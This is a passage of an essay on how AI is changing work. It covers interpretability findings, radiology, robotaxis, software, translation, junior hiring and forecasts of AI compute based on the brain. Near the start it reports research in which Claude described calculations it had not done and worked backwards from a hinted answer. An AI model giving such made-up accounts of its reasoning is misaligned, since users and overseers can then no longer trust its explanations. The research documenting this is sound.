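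Language models don't have to do long sums this way. Current models can write out the steps or run a calculator, and a model that writes out the carried digits is using the schoolbook method. But the steps a model writes are not always the ones that produced its answer. When Claude found the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers saw the calculation it described happening inside the network. When it gave the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

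The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the tracing for a prompt of some tens of words. Nobody has shown that the much larger models of 2026 add in the same way. The finding about explanations will probably last longer, because models still learn to explain themselves largely from human text.

### The same verdict by different criteria

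Professional judgement has no standard method, so it is harder to tell whether a machine reaches it the way people do. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared how six language models, two organisations that employ experts, and non-expert volunteers rated the reliability of news outlets. The models often gave the same verdicts as the experts, but their explanations suggested that they may have relied on associations between words, while people used other criteria. Scientific American describes related experiments on headlines in which people justified their verdicts with outside facts, earlier events or their own experience, and the models did not.

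*Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the study, shows the limits of this agreement. Three models classified 2,302 sites from the text of their home pages. They agreed with one of the expert organisations on more than 90% of the sites it rated high or low in credibility. Of the sites it rated medium, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable, Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash split them about evenly. All three were much more likely to call a reliable site unreliable if it leaned to the right.

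The evidence about criteria is weaker than it looks because it comes from asking the models for their reasons, and Claude's account of how it adds numbers shows how misleading such answers can be. People's explanations of their own choices aren't much more reliable. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it.

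The pattern of errors does not depend on anyone's explanations, and it matches what a model would produce if it treated politically charged words as a sign of unreliability. Such a model would do well on the clear cases and badly on the middling ones, and it would misjudge sound right-leaning sites if they used more of those words. Some of the disagreement could also come from missing information, since the expert raters consider things like a site's policy on corrections, which a home page may not mention.

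### What a child hears and what a model reads

Models also learn from orders of magnitude more language than any person does, as Lupyan and colleagues note. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by her early teens, while the largest models train on something like 10 trillion, or 100,000 times as many.

The gap is smaller for grammar. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to at most 100 million words of training text. Its best entries have come close to much larger models on tests of grammar, though not on general knowledge. In 2024 researchers including Fedorenko found that a model trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as one trained on far more. The extra text seems to help mostly with knowledge and reasoning.

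Yann LeCun argues that counting words is unfair to models, because children also see. By his estimate a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes.

Sighted children take in more data through their eyes than there is in the text that a large model trains on. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak, reason and practise law without visual input, so it can't be the main reason children need so little language. Children's bodies and the people who talk to them probably help. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) asks what AI developers could learn from how infants learn from limited data through their senses and other people. Evolution has also built in some of what children would otherwise have to learn.

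The size of a model's training set matters to an employer only if the developer has to supply that much data again for each new job, which is usually unnecessary. A trained model can often learn a new format or procedure from a few examples, much as an educated adult does. The need for so much data is likely to matter more for skills that nobody has written down, since the model's training text offers little to build on.

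### Inferred rules or new ones

These findings bear on a disagreement between Autor, who held that machines infer people's tacit rules, and Susskind, who replied that machines may follow rules of their own. Claude's way of adding is hard to reconcile with Autor's view. Even though the rule for carrying is explicit and explained all over the internet, Claude learned to recite it while adding in another way. Learning from human examples evidently does not guarantee that a machine will acquire the human rule.

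Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to tacit knowledge in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* They asked models to reason about a research problem as a particular scientist would, and another model rated from 1 to 5 how well the results matched that scientist's way of thinking. On whether the reasoning started from the scientist's usual premises, Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 with no information about the scientist, 3.02 with her earlier papers on other topics, and 3.55 with her papers on the same topic. The models seem to have reproduced what she had said about the subject more than how she approached problems in general. This is only modest evidence against Autor, because published papers are a tidied record of someone's thinking and the model that rated the results was small.

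Chess supports Susskind, but it also shows that a machine can arrive at human ideas on its own. In 2022 DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik found that AlphaZero's network represented many ideas that human players use, such as the safety of the king, although it had never seen a human game. In a later study, DeepMind researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that used them. AlphaZero learned the human ideas because they work, and the small networks that learned to carry probably did so for the same reason.

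Whether Autor's or Susskind's explanation fits depends largely on what makes an answer right. Autor's fits well when the right answer is whatever people would say, as in judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a letter sounds rude, because a machine then has to reproduce the patterns in people's judgements. In chess, proofs or a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm, the right answer doesn't depend on people's opinions. A machine can then use any rule that works, as Susskind says, and training on checked results pushes it towards better rules. It will share a person's rule only where the problem favours that rule.

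Rating news sites is also different, because experts' ratings stand in for a truth that is hard to check. A model trained on human text can match those ratings by relying on signs that usually go with them, and its training doesn't force it to find the experts' reasons or better ones. The same is true of much professional work, such as assessing job applicants, business plans or witnesses. In such work, agreement with experts on ordinary cases is weaker evidence that the model will do well on difficult ones.

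### Errors that a person would not make

Two systems that reach the same answers in different ways will tend to fail on different cases. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test of whether models can track other people's beliefs. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 got this right. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered that she thought it held chocolate.

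Ullman doubted that GPT-3.5 could represent beliefs at all. Other researchers later found that many of its errors came from failing to infer that someone can see what is in a transparent bag, and many of the errors disappeared when they spelled this out. A model that cannot represent beliefs will fail throughout a job such as negotiation, while one that is missing a fact about bags will fail only where that fact matters and will improve when someone supplies it. Testers face the same choice between explanations whenever a newer model makes a strange mistake.

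Fellous and colleagues note that newer models can also make mistakes after changes that would not trouble a person. It is hard for a human supervisor to guess which changes will cause them. She will naturally check the cases she found difficult as a trainee, but the machine may handle those easily and fail on a case she would never think to check, as KataGo did when amateurs surrounded its ring of stones.

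When a person and a machine make different errors, having both judge the same case can help catch mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong on only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they will disagree on 9.5% of cases, which a firm can send to a senior colleague. If the firm replaces the person with a second model that shares half of the first model's errors, both will be wrong on 2.5% of cases, ten times as many. Models tend to share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one large set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

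This is a reason to keep some people in work where mistakes are expensive, even after machines match their accuracy. It applies only while their errors remain independent of the machines' errors. If a worker sees the machine's answer first and usually accepts it, she will repeat most of its mistakes, and the firm will gain little from employing her.

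## What has happened in workplaces

Most European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, because each finds cancers the other misses. A Swedish trial that began in 2021 tested whether software could take over some of this work. The researchers randomly divided more than 100,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every image as usual. In the other, software scored each image for risk, two radiologists read the high-risk images, and one read the rest. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the second group and found 29% more cancers in it. In a follow-up from early 2026, the second group had no more cancers discovered between screenings than the first.

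This trial is some of the best evidence that a machine can do part of an expert's central task. How the expert fares afterwards depends on the rest of her job, how much more work customers want, and who is responsible for mistakes. Radiologists have prospered since machines became able to read scans, while many translators have lost work to software.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training.

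The prediction came partly true. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that US regulators had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI reads emergency X-rays of the chest, bones and joints about as well as a general radiologist, but less well than a specialist in those images. It also mistakes nipples for possible tumours, which can lead to unnecessary tests.

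Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been bad career advice for a young doctor. An American radiologist trains for five or six years after medical school, so someone who ignored Hinton and started in 2016 would have finished in about 2022. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners and do not interpret the images, so the shortage is evidence of demand for scans but provides little evidence about what AI can read.

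One reason radiologists kept their jobs is that they do much besides reading images. Researchers who timed radiologists in Vancouver hospitals found in 2013 that they spent about 36% of their working time on interpretation. They spent the rest on things like supervising scans, performing procedures and advising other doctors. If a machine took over all the interpretation, each radiologist could handle

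1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

times as many cases. A hospital whose caseload stayed the same would need 36% fewer radiologists. A hospital whose caseload grew by 4.5% a year would need as many as before after ten years.

Caseloads have grown, partly because populations are ageing and doctors order more scans. AI also contributes. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Eadicicco that it can produce good MRI images from fewer measurements, which lets a hospital scan more patients in a day and so creates more scans to report on.

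The law also keeps radiologists involved where software might work alone. US regulators have approved most image-reading products as aids for clinicians, and a hospital that used the software without a radiologist would itself be responsible for the software's mistakes. Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist, argues in Xataka that the European Union's AI Act rules out replacement because it requires a radiologist to supervise diagnostic AI. But the Act's duties for such devices had not taken effect by 2026, so they cannot explain why software had not replaced radiologists in the previous ten years.

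Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He was right that a machine need not see a scan as a radiologist does, but he generalized from one task to the whole job without considering the job's other tasks. Based on the Vancouver figures, hospitals could save up to about a third of radiologists' time if legal barriers fell. That would save a lot of money but would not come close to eliminating the profession.

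### Driving

Taxi drivers have less of this protection because driving is nearly their whole job. So far, the difficulty of automating driving safely has protected them. In 2004, no vehicle finished the US defence department's first desert race for driverless cars, and the best one covered about seven miles. A year later, five finished, and the winner, Stanley, covered 132 miles in just under seven hours.

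Google began a driverless car project in 2009, which later became the company Waymo. In 2020, near Phoenix, Arizona, Waymo began offering the public rides with no one in the driving seat. In February 2026 it said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu, its largest Chinese rival, had reported about 250,000 a week the previous autumn. Waymo's figure comes to about 57,000 rides a day, while Uber's drivers and couriers completed more than 30 million trips a day in 2025.

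Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars measure distances with lasers and radar in all directions at once, and remote staff advise them in confusing situations. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's researchers counted 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places. The company has an interest in this comparison, but US firms must report such crashes to the government, so outsiders can check the count.

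It took a long time to collect this evidence because serious accidents are rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that would normally cause three deaths has only a 5% chance of causing none, so the distance is

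3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Developers also use simulators and count minor crashes, which are more common, but they can't repeat a city's real traffic forty million times, as AlphaZero could when it played forty million games of chess.

One accident can also halt a service that took years to develop. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the robotaxi dragged her about twenty feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

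Most of the delay before 2020 happened because no machine could drive safely in a city without a person ready to take over. It is less clear why the services have stayed small since then. Snow and unfamiliar roads still cause problems, but even with software that drove perfectly, a company would have to buy cars, build depots, map each city and get permits.

### Software

Programmers face few of these delays, because a firm can give them a new tool in an afternoon.

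*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for approval before they become part of the product. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

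Not all of the increase came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools with that of coworkers in the same months, they estimated that the tools multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Developers gained 44% in newer parts of the company's code and about 12% in parts written before 2022, where the gain could also be due to chance.

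The company soon ran short of people to check the work. Total pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. As the load grew, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automatic reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this measure would miss faults that take years to surface.

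If total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and output per developer to 2.09 times, the number of developers submitting code grew by about half. Some of the added developers were probably managers who had written little code before, since managers' output rose most. Even so, the number of people submitting code did not fall as machines came to write most of the company's code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether AI tools lead to more finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more sets of changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. Demirer and colleagues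 also checked four app marketplaces. Developers were launching more apps, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen.

They explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. A simple version of their model is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished software, X is code and H is human work such as reviewing and launching. The exponent of −3 follows from their estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, while the equal weights of ½ are only for illustration. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Raising X to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises Y to 1.24. An unlimited supply of code would raise it to only 1.26.

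The limit holds only while H stays fixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, machines had begun to take over reviewing too, and any later stage that machines can do will no longer limit the rest. The 30% figure therefore measures how far automation had spread along the chain by early 2026. It may miss some gains, because it leaves out software that firms write for their own use.

### Translation

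Translators have fared worse than programmers. Google moved its free translation service to neural networks in 2016, before language models reached the public. In a 2025 study, Carl Frey, who co-wrote the 2013 estimates of automation risk, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions where people used Google Translate more and less. They estimated that without it, there would have been about 28,000 more new translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Regions differ in many other ways, so the exact number is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

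Language models have probably done translators further harm. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in early 2024, and 36% of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the figure may be too high. But a study of a freelance marketplace also found that translators won fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers did better.

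Translators lack most of the protections that radiologists had. A commercial translator's job consists largely of turning one text into another, which is what translation software does. Few countries require a licence for ordinary translation. Many customers, such as someone reading foreign reviews of a hotel, will accept mistakes in exchange for a free and instant result. Demand for translation has grown enormously, but machines meet most of the new demand without the reader hiring a translator.

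Many translators now correct a machine's draft for a lower rate per word, so their loss appears in their pay before it appears in employment figures. If a translator's rate falls from 10 cents a word to 5 cents, she has to edit twice as many words a day to keep her income, and clients have to buy twice as many words for all translators to keep theirs. Interpreters in courts and hospitals, and translators of novels and contracts, still have clients who care about the difference between human and machine work. A forecaster who counted only jobs would miss much of the substitution that has already happened.

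### The gap for young workers

Early evidence from payroll records does not show mass displacement across the labour market. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 4% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with 6% overall.

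Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers elsewhere (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

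Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down, which graduates learn at university and language models learn from text. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused any of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

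Remote work is the main rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring. It makes new recruits harder to supervise and teach, and so less appealing to hire, and it spread through much the same occupations as AI. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their suitability for working from home. Taken separately, higher exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they put both into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank, often to nothing measurable. The timing also points away from AI, because the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release, as the Harvard economist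 David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for remote work and still found a gap. The gap kept widening from mid-2025 to mid-2026, after the period that Lambert and Schindler studied, when remote work was no longer new. Remote work is therefore a good explanation for the start of the decline but a weaker one for its recent growth. Remote work and AI may also be linked. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could read. An employer who already sends a junior analyst written instructions and receives a file back could send the same instructions to a language model.

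If AI were keeping graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when firms were using AI more widely than in any earlier graduation season. The rate among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% (Reporter.gr, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*), and summer averages since 2022 had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% (TechRadar, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*).

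These results are compatible with the payroll gap. If a graduate who hoped to be a programmer works in a café instead, employment in programming is lower but the unemployment rate does not rise. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that 42% of recent American graduates are underemployed, meaning they work in jobs that do not usually require a degree. The figure does not show the cause.

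Early figures may also overstate lasting job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that a new technology's job losses appear before job creation, and it separates employment at existing firms from employment at new ones. The main ADP sample includes only firms that were ADP clients throughout the period from 2021, so it leaves out firms founded since then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses.

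### Why slow adoption proves little

In September 2023, 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. The share was about 10% two years later. In November 2025 the bureau changed its question to cover AI use in any part of the business, and the share rose to about 18%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that it had reached 22%. The survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI is higher. It also counts any use at all, so a firm that drafts one newsletter a month with ChatGPT is included.

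Firms have been slow to adopt useful technology before. American cities had central power stations from the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and just over half in 1920. The economic historian Paul David found that owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came from new factories with a motor on each machine, and few owners built those until their old buildings wore out. The low share in 1900 was therefore not evidence that electric motors couldn't do the work.

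Slow adoption is weak evidence that machines cannot do a job, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that machines can and cannot do a certain job. She expects a 20% chance that firms would switch to machines within three years if machines can do the job, and a 2% chance that firms would switch by mistake if they cannot. If firms have not switched after three years, the odds that machines can do the job are multiplied by 0.80 / 0.98, and her probability falls from 50% to 45%. If firms have switched, the odds are multiplied by ten, and her probability rises to 91%.

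The 2% allows for employers who misjudge what a machine can do. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. A substitution that lasts several years is therefore better evidence than the announcement of one.

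A delay in replacing workers is also stronger evidence of the machines' limits when employers could easily have switched. A hospital may keep its radiologists for legal reasons long after software matches them, so their continued employment is little evidence of what the software can do. A software company needs nobody's permission to give an agent its whole backlog, and it pays far less for the agent than for a developer. If such companies still employ as many programmers in five years, despite much better models, that will be real evidence that the machines cannot do the whole job, or that customers want much more software than programmers could previously write. Counting both programmers and software releases would help distinguish these explanations, because growing demand would raise both.

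## Forecasts that use the human brain as a measure

A company that still employs all its programmers may only be waiting for better machines, and past adoption is a poor guide to how long it will wait. Some forecasters have tried to estimate the wait from the human brain, because it is the one system that certainly has human-level intelligence. Using this method may look inconsistent with rejecting the AI fallacy, since the amount of computing a brain does seems irrelevant if machines need not work like brains.

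Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives the analogy of someone who wants to build a brick bridge but knows only a steel one. If she can work out that 100,000 bricks would do the work of that steel, she knows that many are enough, but not how many fewer would do. In the same way, a forecaster can treat the brain as evidence of how much computing is enough for human-level work. A better design might need much less, and engineers might take a long time to find any design that works.

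### Matching the hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began comparing computers with the brain in the 1970s, when he tried to give computers stereoscopic vision and found them far too slow. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems and argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were powerful enough and the field lacked ideas.

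Moravec's best-known calculation starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, counts about a million nerve fibres leaving it, each of which reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

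10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimated that matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. The paper predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

He was roughly right about the hardware. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card that does about 8 × 10^13 operations a second. But a home computer with that card does not have human-level intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made a similar forecast with a higher figure, 2 × 10^16 operations a second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. A card at about that price in 2023 did about 4 × 10^13, or 1/500 of his figure. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used several estimates of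 the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century.

Carlsmith notes that both Moravec and Kurzweil knew that hardware was not enough and argued separately that the software would follow. Their forecasts depended mostly on those arguments, because people could be able to buy a fast enough computer without knowing what to run on it.

### How much computing a brain does

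Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI would match people. He consulted more than thirty experts and relied most on a count of the signals that pass between nerve cells. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions between cells, and an average cell fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes between 10^13 and 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal gives a range of

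10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second.

He judged that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals probably do not add much to this. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

Estimates for the retina show how uncertain such figures are. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its signals more accurately use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling those figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP a second. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence that his main range was too low, since the networks may do far more arithmetic than the job requires.

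Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer from 2020, performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, 400 times his central estimate. If that estimate is right, hardware fast enough to run a human-level machine existed before he published it.

### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, studied the computing that developers need to train such a machine. Training turns computing and data into software that nobody could write by hand, so its cost is one measure of how hard the software is to get. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

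Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, so Ajeya Cotra used six biological anchors to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists her median estimate for each anchor, in FLOP assuming 2020 algorithms, and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain computes from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
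| Short horizon | A network with about a brain's computing power learns from results that take seconds or minutes to judge | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Results take up to about 12 days to judge | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Results take up to about 30 years to judge | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

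She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

For the three horizon anchors she used a formula of the form

training FLOP = F × H × N.

F is the computing the model does for each second of experience, which Cotra put at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. H is the horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. N is the number of horizons of experience the model needs, which rises with the size of the network. A horizon a thousand times longer therefore means a thousand times as much computing. It takes minutes to tell whether a model handled a customer-service call well, but it may take years to tell whether its business strategy worked. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

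To turn FLOP into a date, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She then calculated the probability that some developer could afford enough computing in each year. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

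Two years later, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now thought that a less capable model than she had assumed would be transformative, and that short-horizon training might be enough to produce it. AI had also progressed faster than she expected.

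### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check, because developers have already passed it. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* sets out the sum. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP a second has by then done

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

That much computing cost about $10 million in 2019. DeepMind had already used about a tenth as much to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that something so valuable could be built so cheaply without someone having already done it. She also noted that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For these reasons, she set her median for the anchor at 10^28 rather than 10^24.

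Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26. These are 20 and 500 times the lifetime figure, but neither model could do everything that an educated adult can. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, then a lifetime of its computing is not enough to match an adult with today's methods. Grok 4's training still used five times a lifetime's computing if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, but only a two-thousandth of it if the figure is 10^21.

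The models also used computation differently from a child, who starts with a brain shaped by evolution. By age 13, a child's brain has done about 4 × 10^23 FLOP and she has heard perhaps 10^8 words, or 4 × 10^15 FLOP per word. If GPT-4 trained on about 10^13 words, it used 2 × 10^12 FLOP per word, 2,000 times less. The gap for language alone is smaller, because much of a child's computation goes to seeing and moving. Still, models seem to make up for doing less computation per word by training on far more words.

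A reader commenting on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* argues that an animal can get twice as much experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so brains evolved to use more computing to learn as much as possible from scarce data. On this view, a smaller network could match a brain if it had plenty of data. Another reader replies that the larger network still learns faster from new data, and that this is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

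For work that is well documented in text, such as law or programming, a machine may need less processing power than a human brain has, though this is probably not true for a trade with few records.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, thinks such calculations are worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they also use computation very differently, and that comparing them by computation looks more reasonable only because we know so little about either.

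He thinks it is possible to build a mind with much less computing than a brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't always possible. The date of human-level AI depends on the available hardware, on how much researchers know, and on how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters can graph the available hardware, but not the other two.

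Cotra did include a rate at which algorithms improve, and Yudkowsky tested it against the past. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years, researchers in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times the computing it used. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. This is a good objection to assuming that inventions steadily reduce the computing needed. The objection is weaker for short periods in which the main methods stay the same, as they largely have since 2020.

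Defenders of the report reply that it doesn't predict which method will succeed. Epoch AI calls training one huge model an unusually brute-force approach, and treats the report's date as a "soft upper bound" because someone may find a more efficient method sooner. On his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky also picked out conclusions that rest on fewer assumptions. One was that AI models would probably become comparable in size to the human brain within about a decade.

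Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's energy use does not quite refute the bridge argument. A brain's energy use is no guide to a chip's, but Carlsmith asks how much computing would be enough to reproduce what the brain's cells do, and nobody can do a similar conversion for watts. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against a median date based on that amount of computing. Evidence that an amount is sufficient doesn't show that the true requirement is as likely to be above it as below it, and new knowledge mostly lowers the requirement.

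### What the forecast got wrong

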